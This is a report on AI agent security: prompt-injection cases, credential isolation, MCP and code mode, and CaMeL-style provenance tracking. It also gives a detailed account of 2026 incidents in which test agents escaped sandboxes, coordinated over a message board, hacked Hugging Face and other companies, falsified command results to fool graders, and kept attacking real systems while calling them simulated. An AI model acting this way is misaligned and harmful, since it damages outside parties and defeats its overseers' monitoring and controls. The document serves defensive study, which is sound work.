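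This kind of check is harder to build for a service that someone else runs. If a company lets its agent use GitHub, the proxy has to recognise the company's accounts and work out which project each request would change. Even then, the agent could leak data by writing it to a public project in the company's own account.

### When the user delivers the attack

A more suspicious model might have ignored the instructions in the Cowork file. In February 2026, Anthropic tested a harder case, in which the malicious instructions came from the user. In a controlled exercise, a researcher emailed an employee what looked like a routine request to run a prompt in Claude Code, and the employee ran it. The prompt included ordinary set-up steps, but it also asked Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent out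 the credentials 24 times.

The result comes from one carefully written prompt, so it does not mean that Claude leaks credentials 96% of the time. But it shows a weakness in defences that rely on the model's judgement. Those defences look for a conflict between what the user wants and what the agent is about to do, and here there was none. The model had no way to know that the user had copied the request from an attacker. Anthropic notes that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same.

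Limits enforced outside the model would have worked regardless of the model's judgment. File permissions could have hidden the credentials, and a network rule could have blocked the unfamiliar server.

After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt on Slack, a workplace chat service, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The team added distinctive text to the discussion so that it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

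### Keeping credentials out of the sandbox

Like agents on personal computers, hosted agents often run close to credentials. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* explains that developers often run the harness in the same container as the agent's files, which puts the agent's code next to the credentials. Anthropic's hosted service, Managed Agents, runs the harness outside the sandbox. According to Arcade, which has its own products for connecting agents to services, Managed Agents keeps access tokens in a vault, a separate store for secrets, and uses a proxy to make calls that need them.

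With this design, the bug-report agent's code would send its email request to the proxy. The proxy would add the email account's token, forward the request to the email service and return only the result. Arcade reports that the separation also cut the median wait for the model's first output by about 60%, because a container no longer has to start first.

The agent can't copy a token it never receives, but it can still misuse the access the token provides. An agent hijacked by prompt injection could send a request through the proxy to email customer records to an attacker, and the proxy would add the correct token. The harm depends on what the token allows. If the agent's database token covers only the customer who filed the report, an injection can expose only that customer's records. If the token also expires after an hour, a thief who copies it has little time to use it. A permanent password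 for the whole database would expose every customer's records, possibly for months.

Read-only access prevents an agent from changing live data, and Anthropic considers an agent that can only read a database suitable for far more uses than one that can also change it. Read-only access doesn't protect privacy, however, because an attacker can steal data by reading it.

#### Actions that nobody can undo

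Restoring a snapshot can't recall an email or reverse a payment. Developers can require human approval only for such actions, which also reduces approval fatigue. Each approval request should show the actual recipient and contents, because an agent compromised by prompt injection might describe the action misleadingly.

Developers can sometimes make an action reversible. An email service could hold each message for ten minutes before sending it, and a database could mark records as deleted and erase them a month later. Neither method helps if another system acts on the change immediately.

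Nobody has a general way to identify irreversible actions in advance. The same database command may be harmless on a test copy and disastrous on live data. A single command-line tool can perform both reversible and irreversible actions, so a rule based on the tool's name would be either too strict or too loose.

Logs help people reconstruct what happened. OpenAI says Codex can record approval decisions, the use of outside tools and each connection the network proxy allowed or refused. But Anthropic warns that, after a successful prompt injection, the log may show only an authorised call that worked. It therefore prefers to inspect tool output before the model reads it, although this slows the agent and misses some attacks.

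### The Model Context Protocol

Developers once had to write a separate connection for each combination of agent and outside service. In November 2024, Anthropic launched the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that replaces these connections with a common format. An MCP server lists tools, such as "search the customer database", with instructions for using each one. Any agent that supports the protocol can use these tools.

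In *Code Mode*, Varda and Pai of Cloudflare explain how an ordinary tool call works. The model writes a special marker and then a structured message with the tool's name and inputs. The harness sends the message to the MCP server and returns the reply to the model, as it does with the output of shell commands.

Willison worries that MCP encourages people to assemble the lethal trifecta by accident, for example by combining one server that provides private files, another that provides web pages, and a third that sends messages. Each maker can secure its own server but can't control which other servers people use with it.

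A tool can also change after someone approves it. Users can inspect the code of an MCP server that runs on their own computer and keep a fixed version, but the operator of a remote server can change what it does at any time. Anthropic keeps reviewing the servers in its directory and recommends trying others with fake data first. Neither measure is a complete fix, because a server can behave well during a test and change the next day. An agent could ask for approval again whenever a tool's description changes, but the server's behaviour might change while the description stays the same.

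A server that isn't malicious can still deliver an attack. For example, a GitHub connector may pass every security check and then load project documentation that contains an attacker's instructions into the model's context.

#### Calling tools by writing code

In 2025 Cloudflare and Anthropic each described a design in which the model writes a program that calls the tools. The main aim was to save tokens. With ordinary tool calls, the model reads the description of every available tool at the start and every result along the way. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* gives the example of copying a meeting transcript from Google Drive into Salesforce, a sales database. With ordinary calls, the model has to read the transcript and write it out again, which could add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting.

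In the new design, the model writes a short program that fetches the transcript and passes it directly to Salesforce. The model needs to read only the descriptions of the two tools involved, and the transcript stays in the sandbox. In one example, Anthropic estimates that this cuts token use from 150,000 to 2,000. AIMultiple's *Code execution with MCP* reports a smaller saving from a separate test. Input fell by 78.5%, from 771,000 tokens to 165,000, but output grew to 2.2 times its previous size because the model had to write the programs.

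Varda and Pai also argue that models write code better than they write tool calls, because their training data contains millions of real programs and comparatively few tool calls, most of them artificial.

Cloudflare runs each program in a new V8 isolate with no internet access. The program can reach anything outside the isolate only through bindings, objects that represent particular services. When the bug-report program calls a binding to look up a customer, the request goes to a supervisor outside the isolate. The supervisor holds the access token, adds it to the request, and forwards the request to the MCP server.

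Varda and Pai consider bindings cleaner than network filters. A filter has to distinguish legitimate requests from others by their traffic, while a binding offers only the functions its author included. A binding would avoid the mistake in the Cowork case if it always used the customer's own account and gave the program no way to supply another key.

A 2026 follow-up by Carey, also titled *Code Mode*, applies the design to Cloudflare's entire service, which has more than 2,500 functions. The model gets two tools, one to search for functions and one to run code that uses them. Their descriptions take about 1,000 tokens, while describing every function as a separate tool would take 1.17 million. The user chooses permissions when connecting, and the agent's access token covers only those. According to Cloudflare's *Code mode for MCP server portals*, the company offered code mode as the default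 in its portals in March 2026. These portals put several MCP servers behind one address.

The model never reads data that stays in the sandbox, so instructions planted in that data can't influence it. Anthropic's version can also replace names and email addresses with placeholders before the model reads a result, then restore the real values when the program passes them to another tool. But the bug-report agent still has to read the report. If text in the report leads the model to write a program that emails the customer database to an attacker, the isolate will run it. Anthropic acknowledges that code execution, unlike ordinary tool calls, needs a secure sandbox, resource limits and monitoring.

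### CaMeL tracks where data came from

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes a way to address that weakness. Its system, CaMeL, also has a model write a program that calls tools, but the model must write the program before untrusted text can influence it.

CaMeL builds on the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model reads the user's request and plans the work, but never reads emails, web pages or files. A quarantined model with no tools extracts information from those. An attacker who controls a file can therefore mislead the quarantined model but can't add a step to the plan.

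The separation leaves a gap. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) illustrates it with an example from the CaMeL paper. A user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested in a meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model plans to find the notes, extract the name and address, fetch the document and send it. If an attacker has altered the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address. The agent then follows the correct plan but sends the document to the attacker.

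CaMeL closes this gap by running the plan in its own interpreter for a restricted version of Python. The interpreter attaches a record to each value, listing its sources and the people who may read it. If the program calculates z from x and y, then

sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y),

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

The new value therefore has the sources of both originals, and only people allowed to read both may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy. In the example, the record for Bob's supposed address lists the meeting notes as a source. An email policy could allow known addresses and require the user's approval for any others.

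*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an ordinary sandbox that permits email will also let an agent hijacked by prompt injection send private data in a plausible message. CaMeL checks where the message's contents and the recipient's address came from. It doesn't isolate the host from other code the agent runs, so CaMeL and sandboxing complement each other.

#### Results and costs

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether agents can complete tasks while attackers plant instructions in their data. They acknowledged that prompt injection remained unsolved. Someone has to write and maintain CaMeL's policies, and frequently asking users questions can cause approval fatigue.

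In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with the policy checks on and off. They compared it with their own agent, Randori, which, like CaMeL, tracks where data came from. The set has 16 tasks, with nine attacks on each. They ran everything three times, but some of the CaMeL runs under attack did not finish.

| System | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks resisted |
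|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 239 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 378 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 231 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 357 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 430 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 432 of 432 |

Separating the planner from untrusted text stopped nearly all the attacks without any policies. Adding policies stopped the few that remained but cut the number of completed tasks almost in half. That tradeoff isn't worthwhile on this benchmark, but it might be for a bank, where attackers would look specifically for the gaps that separation leaves.

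The policies block so many legitimate tasks because those tasks need untrusted data to control a sensitive action. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill, the payee's account number comes from the bill. A rule against paying accounts named in untrusted files would block this payment as well as an attacker's. Randori lets the planning model mark such data as acceptable before reading any of it. Both successful attacks on Randori used this exception by replacing the contents of a file that the user had asked the agent to follow. A record of the data's source could not have shown that the payment request was false.

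Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. CaMeL marks a value as secret only when the program changes it, but a program can also reveal a secret by leaving a value unchanged. For example, if a program changes a public value only when an account balance is low, an observer who sees the same value as before can infer that the balance is high. Garby and colleagues proved that their own language avoids this class of leak and checked the proof by computer.

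#### Adapting the idea to other agents

CaMeL's planner has to write the whole program before it knows what the tools will return. This is practical for email and calendars, where the format of each reply is predictable, but harder for an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner prepare branches for many possible screens. The plans averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 and 5 on AgentDojo. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without this protection.

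It also remained vulnerable to what Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. An attacker can't add a step, but can mislead the model that reads the screen so that the program takes a harmful branch already in the plan. For example, if the plan tells the agent to click a cookie notice, an advertisement can imitate one.

Coding agents are another difficult case, because a single shell command can do almost anything. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified version of CaMeL that checked shell commands against a policy based only on the user's request, and found no measurable improvement in security. This version lacked CaMeL's interpreter and quarantined model, so the result is weak evidence about the full system, but it suggests that adding a policy check to an ordinary coding agent isn't enough.

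Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, use the plan to guard against irreversible actions. CaMeL checks each tool call only when the program reaches it, so a plan that lacks a required approval may fail after hours of work. CaMeLoT checks every path through the plan before any tool runs. A security team might require an agent to confirm which computer is affected before disconnecting it from the network:

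A[¬disconnect U confirm].

This means that on all paths (A), the agent does not disconnect the computer until (U) it has called the confirmation tool. If a path breaks the rule, CaMeLoT shows that path to the planning model, which tries to repair the plan. The check may reject some safe plans because it simplifies loops. It can guarantee that the plan includes an approval step, but not that the person approving it understands the consequences. Someone must also decide beforehand which tools need the rule.

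### Trust and identity across several agents

Large jobs often use several agents. A coordinating agent might ask one agent to search a database and another to send messages. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) that protecting each agent with CaMeL does not protect the whole group.

In one test, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The database agent and the coordinator treated the text as untrusted data, and their plans did not change. But the coordinator then included the summary in its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner read the attacker's instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

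Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. If a group has more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted data, some request will let that data change an agent's plan. They assume only that users can ask each agent to use any of its tools and pass on the results.

Their fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into instructions and data. The receiving planner reads only the instructions, and the interpreter keeps anything from a tool out of them. The table shows how often attacks succeeded in 949 attempts for each model and setting.

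| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Even without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack, but Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that adaptive attackers have beaten every leading model in larger tests. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Better models therefore seem to lose less performance under the restrictions, though they still lose some.

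Multi-CaMeL works when one operator controls all the agents and they all follow its rules. This can't be guaranteed when the agents belong to different companies. If a customer's agent asks the bug-report agent for some records, the database may receive only the bug-report agent's token. The database then can't identify the customer who started the request or check whether that customer allowed their agent to make it.

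Anthropic describes two ways to give an agent access to a service. The agent could have its own identity, with permissions that an administrator can limit and revoke separately, or it could act with its user's permissions. A separate identity makes it easier to see which agent did what, but the service still has to establish whom the agent represents. Using the user's permissions makes that clear but may give the agent far more access than one task requires. Anthropic expects a mixture of the two and has called for common standards so that services from different companies can recognise the same agent and the limits on its authority.

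## The 2026 testing incidents and what the laboratories changed

Before July 2026, OpenAI gave every training or testing run its own container, with a command line, Python and sometimes a web browser. Rules outside the container controlled its network access. Some tasks had no internet connection, while others could fetch web pages through a cache that OpenAI controlled.

Many tasks also needed packages. OpenAI writes in its technical report of August 26 that it supplied them through internal mirrors. One mirror ran on JFrog's Artifactory, and many containers used the same credential to reach it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this package service had its own internet access for downloading packages.

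A container without an internet connection could therefore reach a machine that had one, and a flaw in the package service could let an agent bypass the network rules. Many containers shared the service, so a file that one agent left there could reach another, although OpenAI intended most agents to work alone.

### Warnings from May to July

On May 8, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive. The agent had no internet access, so the task was impossible as written, which OpenAI had not intended. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried to get online by attacking the package service, but failed.

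Four days later, an agent in another training run was missing a file from a protein database. It left a note in the package service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. At first this required no hacking, because the shared credential let agents write files.

Agents first gained unintended internet access on May 26, when they exploited the package service with help from information on the message board. Around that time, an internal team noticed some of the forbidden internet access and an agent using the board. Also on May 26, agents in an unrelated experiment that had web access used other people's Hugging Face credentials to create a project on that site. OpenAI found no evidence linking this to the later intrusion.

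The next warning came from ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it without the filters that block such work in its released products, to measure the models' full ability. On June 26, agents taking the test gained administrator control of the package service. A security tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

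The agents continued for another week, until their traffic made the package service unavailable late on July 4. Investigators discovered only then that agents had administrator control. The investigators took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service and reported the flaw to JFrog. The rebuild also erased the message board. Other staff had seen the board in May and June, but the leaders of the July response did not know it existed.

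OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on July 8. The repair had closed the known route to administrator control, but the package service was still connected to the internet, and agents found another way to use that connection.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On July 8, an agent started a new message board in the rebuilt service. Agents stuck on ExploitGym tasks began to look for the answers online and guessed that Hugging Face might store some of them.

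One agent gained administrator rights on the virtual machine running its container and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network rules blocked the attempt, so the agent went through the package service instead.

Between July 11 and 13, agents ran code on 41 of the Hugging Face servers that process datasets. They copied passwords and keys, some private data and four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code on one server to having administrator access across several groups of machines. They changed a private repository and proposed a further change, which never reached a release. They also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used someone's account at another service to store files.

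Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent was responsible, but not which model the agent used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On July 19, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual use of accounts associated with the package service. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents broke out of a container onto the machine running it and gained administrator control of a research cluster. On July 20, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and informed Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on July 21, eight weeks after the first unintended internet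 access. It reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

### Why the agents attacked

Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had trained it to persist with difficult tasks and to work with other agents. A smaller share came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

The agents were trying to cheat on ExploitGym, a case of the reward hacking described earlier. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that agents probed the systems around them more often as training went on. In one task, an agent had to set a particular time for a post on a practice social media site, but the site had no function for this. The agent gained administrator rights on its machine, used them to change the time, and received a reward for doing so.

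A rise during training does not prove that the rewards caused it, but an experiment in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulated tests, the trained model broke out of its sandbox and attacked the company's systems and those of outsiders. The original model did not go as far. Another language model made up the result of every command, so the tests measured the trained model's willingness to attack, not its ability to succeed.

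#### Tasks that no model had solved

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Some of the 198 tasks may be impossible, as ExploitGym's creators had warned, while others may only be very difficult. The distinction may not matter much for preventing an escape, because an agent with a very hard task could behave the same way as one with an impossible task. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the message board when they worked on a task for longer, and its tests allowed some agents far more time for reasoning than its products do.

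Many agents had the expected answer days before they stopped. They had read the public description of ExploitGym and believed that the grader would also check whether they had found the answer by the intended method. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

#### The assessment by METR and Redwood Research

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an outside assessment by METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety. From July 7 to 13, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within four hours, agents had found a general way to produce ExploitGym's answers. The most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the grader worked so that they could deceive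 it.

More than 7% of the transcripts included command results that agents had deliberately falsified. The investigators saw only obvious trials of this method and found no case of an agent altering the original record. The agents seemed to be trying to deceive the grader, and only rarely people. Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI quotes one that read the message board and concluded, "This is wild, multi-agent coordination, clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not."

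METR and Redwood took no payment, but OpenAI supplied the transcripts and agreed the scope with them. The investigators did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the intrusion or the planned repairs. Their work is good evidence of what the agents did that week, but it is not an independent check on whether the repairs are adequate.

#### The effect of the production set-up

OpenAI later reran ExploitGym with the harness and standing instructions from its products. The original tests had used shorter, more general instructions. In preliminary experiments with the product setup, the models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task could fall by a factor of more than 100.

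The result suggests that clear instructions can prevent many attacks, and a laboratory can give them even when it has to turn off its safety filters. But the figure is the reduction that the set-up can achieve, and the usual reduction may be smaller. At the scale of these tests, even a hundredfold reduction might not be enough, because it would still leave seven of the 700 agents in the attack, and a single agent started the July message board.

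### Tests that were online by mistake

Anthropic began searching its own test records two days after OpenAI's disclosure. On July 30, after reviewing 141,006 runs, it announced three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth, from January, in records that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

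All four incidents happened in exercises that Irregular, a cybersecurity company, had built for Anthropic. In each, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, so Claude could reach the internet without having to escape a sandbox.

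| Model | What happened | When signs appeared that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Entered the systems of a real company with the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful package that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's systems | Repeatedly concluded that it was in a simulation |
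| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped after concluding that the target was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems | Had already been unable to abort its task |

In July, Anthropic considered these cases closer to operational failures than to model failures, because Claude had written that it believed the systems were part of a simulation. Anthropic withdrew this explanation in its September 9 report. Claude had ignored strong evidence that the internet was real, and Anthropic now thought its first analysis had relied too much on Claude's stated beliefs.

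An experiment with the Mythos 5 transcript supports the later view. Anthropic restarted the model from points in the transcript and edited the evidence to make it less plausible that the model was in a simulation. The model acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but it mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model may also have stopped by luck, since it usually continued when Anthropic restarted it.

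Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The models wrote every time that they thought the environment was simulated, as it was, so these rates may not predict their behavior on the real internet.

#### Google and Meta

Google's cases also came from Irregular's tests. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Gemini used basic hacking methods to enter three companies' systems in May. The exercise's fictional target had the same name as a real company, and someone had left internet access on by mistake. Gemini stopped when it recognised that the companies were real. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, reports that it took no information.

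Sabin lists Meta among the companies whose models were involved in similar breaches. Irregular told Sabin that the security problems behind Google's incidents had also caused incidents with other laboratories' models. A person familiar with the matter said the laboratories and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so they had different expectations about internet access. A single supplier's mistake could therefore affect several laboratories, and none of them would find it by inspecting its own sandboxes.

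### Access that people had granted

On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another case involving Claude Mythos 5. Its researchers had deliberately given the model internet access and turned off its safeguards against hacking. The model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that the model did not escape its sandbox and that the institute found no resulting harm.

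Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes a milder group of cases. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that a site restricted to users with a token or a paid account, and bypassed limits in its own web-fetching tool. It also used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies, and Anthropic informed each agency and the White House. Anthropic describes the real-world effect as minimal.

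In these cases, Claude was meant to have an open connection. The remaining limits were a website's own restrictions, a tool's rules and Claude's judgement about how to act. A sandbox that permits web access usually cannot distinguish appropriate form submissions from inappropriate ones.

### The incidents by cause

| Cause | Cases | What failed | Most direct repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | OpenAI and Hugging Face | The package service, which linked isolated containers to the internet | Remove the link and add independent network limits |
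| Wrong configuration | Anthropic's four incidents, Google's three and Meta's | A network setting in an outside company's test environment | Check that the connection is closed before every test |
| Access granted on purpose | The UK AI Security Institute's test and Anthropic's October cases | The agent's judgement, and restrictions in websites and tools | Withdraw live access, or check each action before it runs |

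OpenAI's case fits partly in more than one row. The package service's maker did not know about its flaws, but OpenAI chose to give the service an internet connection and to share one credential among many containers. The repair in early July removed the shared credential from new runs but left the internet connection in place.

As with Alibaba's mining agent, a separate kernel would have done little to prevent most of these incidents, though a microVM might have stopped the agents that broke out of a container on July 19.

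### What OpenAI changed

On July 20, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running. It ran every workload on its research container platform inside a microVM and at first blocked all outgoing traffic. It also cut the platform off from the package service and later removed that service.

Stopping the models took longer. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down everything that used models from the research model's family and locked away the models' parameters. They then found another saved version and shut it down on July 29. OpenAI has since been building tools that can find and stop tests across the company by type of task, agent or workload.

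The permanent design requires virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted code. It also restricts network access separately at the sandbox and at the cluster of machines around it. An agent that took over its sandbox would still be subject to the cluster's restrictions, which it should not be able to change.

The benefit depends on the two sets of controls failing independently. If they did, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, both would fail together one time in a million. If both sets trust the same service, a single flaw in it could defeat them both, which would remove much of this advantage. The old package service created this weakness, so OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that sandboxes can reach.

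High-risk workloads may now use only a cache of internet material, and only when a specific workflow needs it. This is safer than a live connection, but the cache has become part of the trusted computing base. OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to regularly attack the environment, partly because routine system changes can reopen old gaps.

#### Monitoring and the decision to stop

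OpenAI already monitored the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work. These monitors did not cover the ExploitGym tests. They must now cover all reinforcement learning and all testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For OpenAI's more capable Astra models, they must cover all tool use.

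OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. The test favoured the monitors, because OpenAI had improved them with the incident in mind. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads transcripts afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it judged from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Anthropic reports that its live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught such behaviour.

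In June, staff received an alert and let the test continue, so OpenAI has changed its rule for stopping tests. After the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a system that stops a test if nobody responds. On July 19 the response took hours, so a 30-minute limit would have been a large improvement, but an agent can still do a lot of damage in half an hour.

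OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. As of August 26, some research was slowly resuming, but the largest planned training run remained on hold while OpenAI tested its safeguards on smaller runs. In October, METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI had used in July to monitor its internal agents.

### What Anthropic and its testing partners changed

Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on July 23, while it was still searching for incidents. Before restarting them, it moved high-risk internal tests to stronger isolation and added a classifier that checks for attempts to leave the sandbox and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. At the end of August, some were still paused,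 pending manual review or a better classifier.

A search of recent internal tests found no case in which a model had broken out of Anthropic's own sandbox to reach forbidden outside systems. It found several incorrect settings that models had used, but none led to a breach elsewhere. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment, and had paid too little attention to tests run by other companies.

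Outside organisations that test the laboratory's unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now commit to rules for sandboxing. By default, the sandbox may connect only to the model, and the keys for that connection must stay outside the sandbox. Testers must check the connection before every evaluation. They must also have the model try to escape under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside another sandbox.

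Other rules deal with the model's behaviour. Testers confirm that each task has a solution, because agents often look for other routes when a target is offline or a task is broken. The prompt must state which systems the agent may attack. It should also give limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than say that there is no internet access. If a wrong setting leaves the connection open, that statement is false and can lead the model to treat real systems as simulated, but the instruction still applies.

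Irregular said it had fixed all known problems on its side, and Google said its testing partner had changed its procedures. Procedures can still fail if people apply them badly, so the check before each test matters more than these assurances.

These rules allowed some tests to keep live internet access if Anthropic and the tester could detect and stop forbidden actions. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic went further in October, cutting off live web access for all of its own evaluations. The suspension removes the connection that Claude had misused in evaluations, but it does not cover internal use of Claude, where some of the October cases occurred.

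## The dispute over whether isolation is enough

OpenAI and Anthropic responded to the incidents with stronger sandboxes, more monitoring and changes to training. People outside the companies disagreed about which mattered most. Many security engineers thought ordinary isolation, done properly, would have prevented the attacks. Many AI safety researchers replied that capable models will keep finding flaws in sandboxes, so developers must also monitor the models and train them not to look for these flaws.

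Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy proposed rules for sandboxing AI systems before today's agents existed, in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), and divided the task into seven problems. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) lists information leaks, attacks from inside the container and the manipulation of people among them. A stronger barrier around the code does little to stop an agent from persuading someone to let it out.

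### The case for better separation

In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the security engineer Horatau (2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was mainly a failure of security operations. OpenAI took a model that could find and exploit flaws, told it to be persistent and ran it in an environment unsuited to hostile code. The agents had separate containers, but the package service linked them to one another and to the internet. Many agents shared a credential, so the service could not tell them apart.

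Horatau points out that engineers have struggled with sandboxes for more than 30 years. Browser makers now assume that an attacker will eventually break the sandbox, so they add further barriers and monitoring to limit the damage. OpenAI did not plan for such a failure and did not fully clean up after the first compromise. Leftover material let another model regain administrator access to the package service in July. Horatau concludes that much of the models' apparent capability came from the combination of the models and a weak environment.

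The security researcher Thomas Ptacek goes further, saying in a comment quoted by Willison (2026) that a freely available model from 2025, with suitable hacking software around it, could escape a sandbox like OpenAI's and attack most networks. A commentary in CyberScoop similarly calls AI capability the least useful part of the story.

Another argument for isolation is that the alternatives are unreliable. Willison describes how the security researcher Johann Rehberger attacked the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, succeeding about 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude detected the harmful program and issued a command to stop it, but the classifier blocked that command. Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and no valuable credentials.

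The 2026 record largely supports the security engineers. A closed connection would have prevented the incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta, however the models behaved. But organisations often fail to apply well-known controls. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry body, notes that several controls it recommends, including allowlists for outgoing traffic, are still future goals at leading laboratories.

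### The case against relying on it

An experiment at the security company Trail of Bits gives the best reason to doubt that good practice is enough. In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, Dinaburg (2026) describes asking an agent to escape from an ordinary virtual machine on a Linux computer and read a file on the host. The agent used GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work.

After about an hour, the agent attacked a recently disclosed flaw in the host's kernel and froze the computer. Dinaburg counts this as an escape, although the attack did not fully work. After Dinaburg installed every available update, the agent escaped through flaws whose fixes had not reached that version of Linux. Dinaburg then rebuilt the virtual machine software from its latest source code, with only the necessary features. In a run of about 12 hours, the agent found another way out by combining several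 flaws, three of them previously unknown.

Installing updates promptly would not have stopped the last escape, because no update existed. But the experiment ran on one developer's computer, and Dinaburg had turned off the host's protections against some processor flaws, though the agent failed to exploit those flaws reliably. The agent also started on the host, so it could have cheated, and Dinaburg planned to check the final attack for that. The experiment shows that a skilled agent can escape from a common set-up, but not how often an agent would escape from a system that specialists had designed to resist it.

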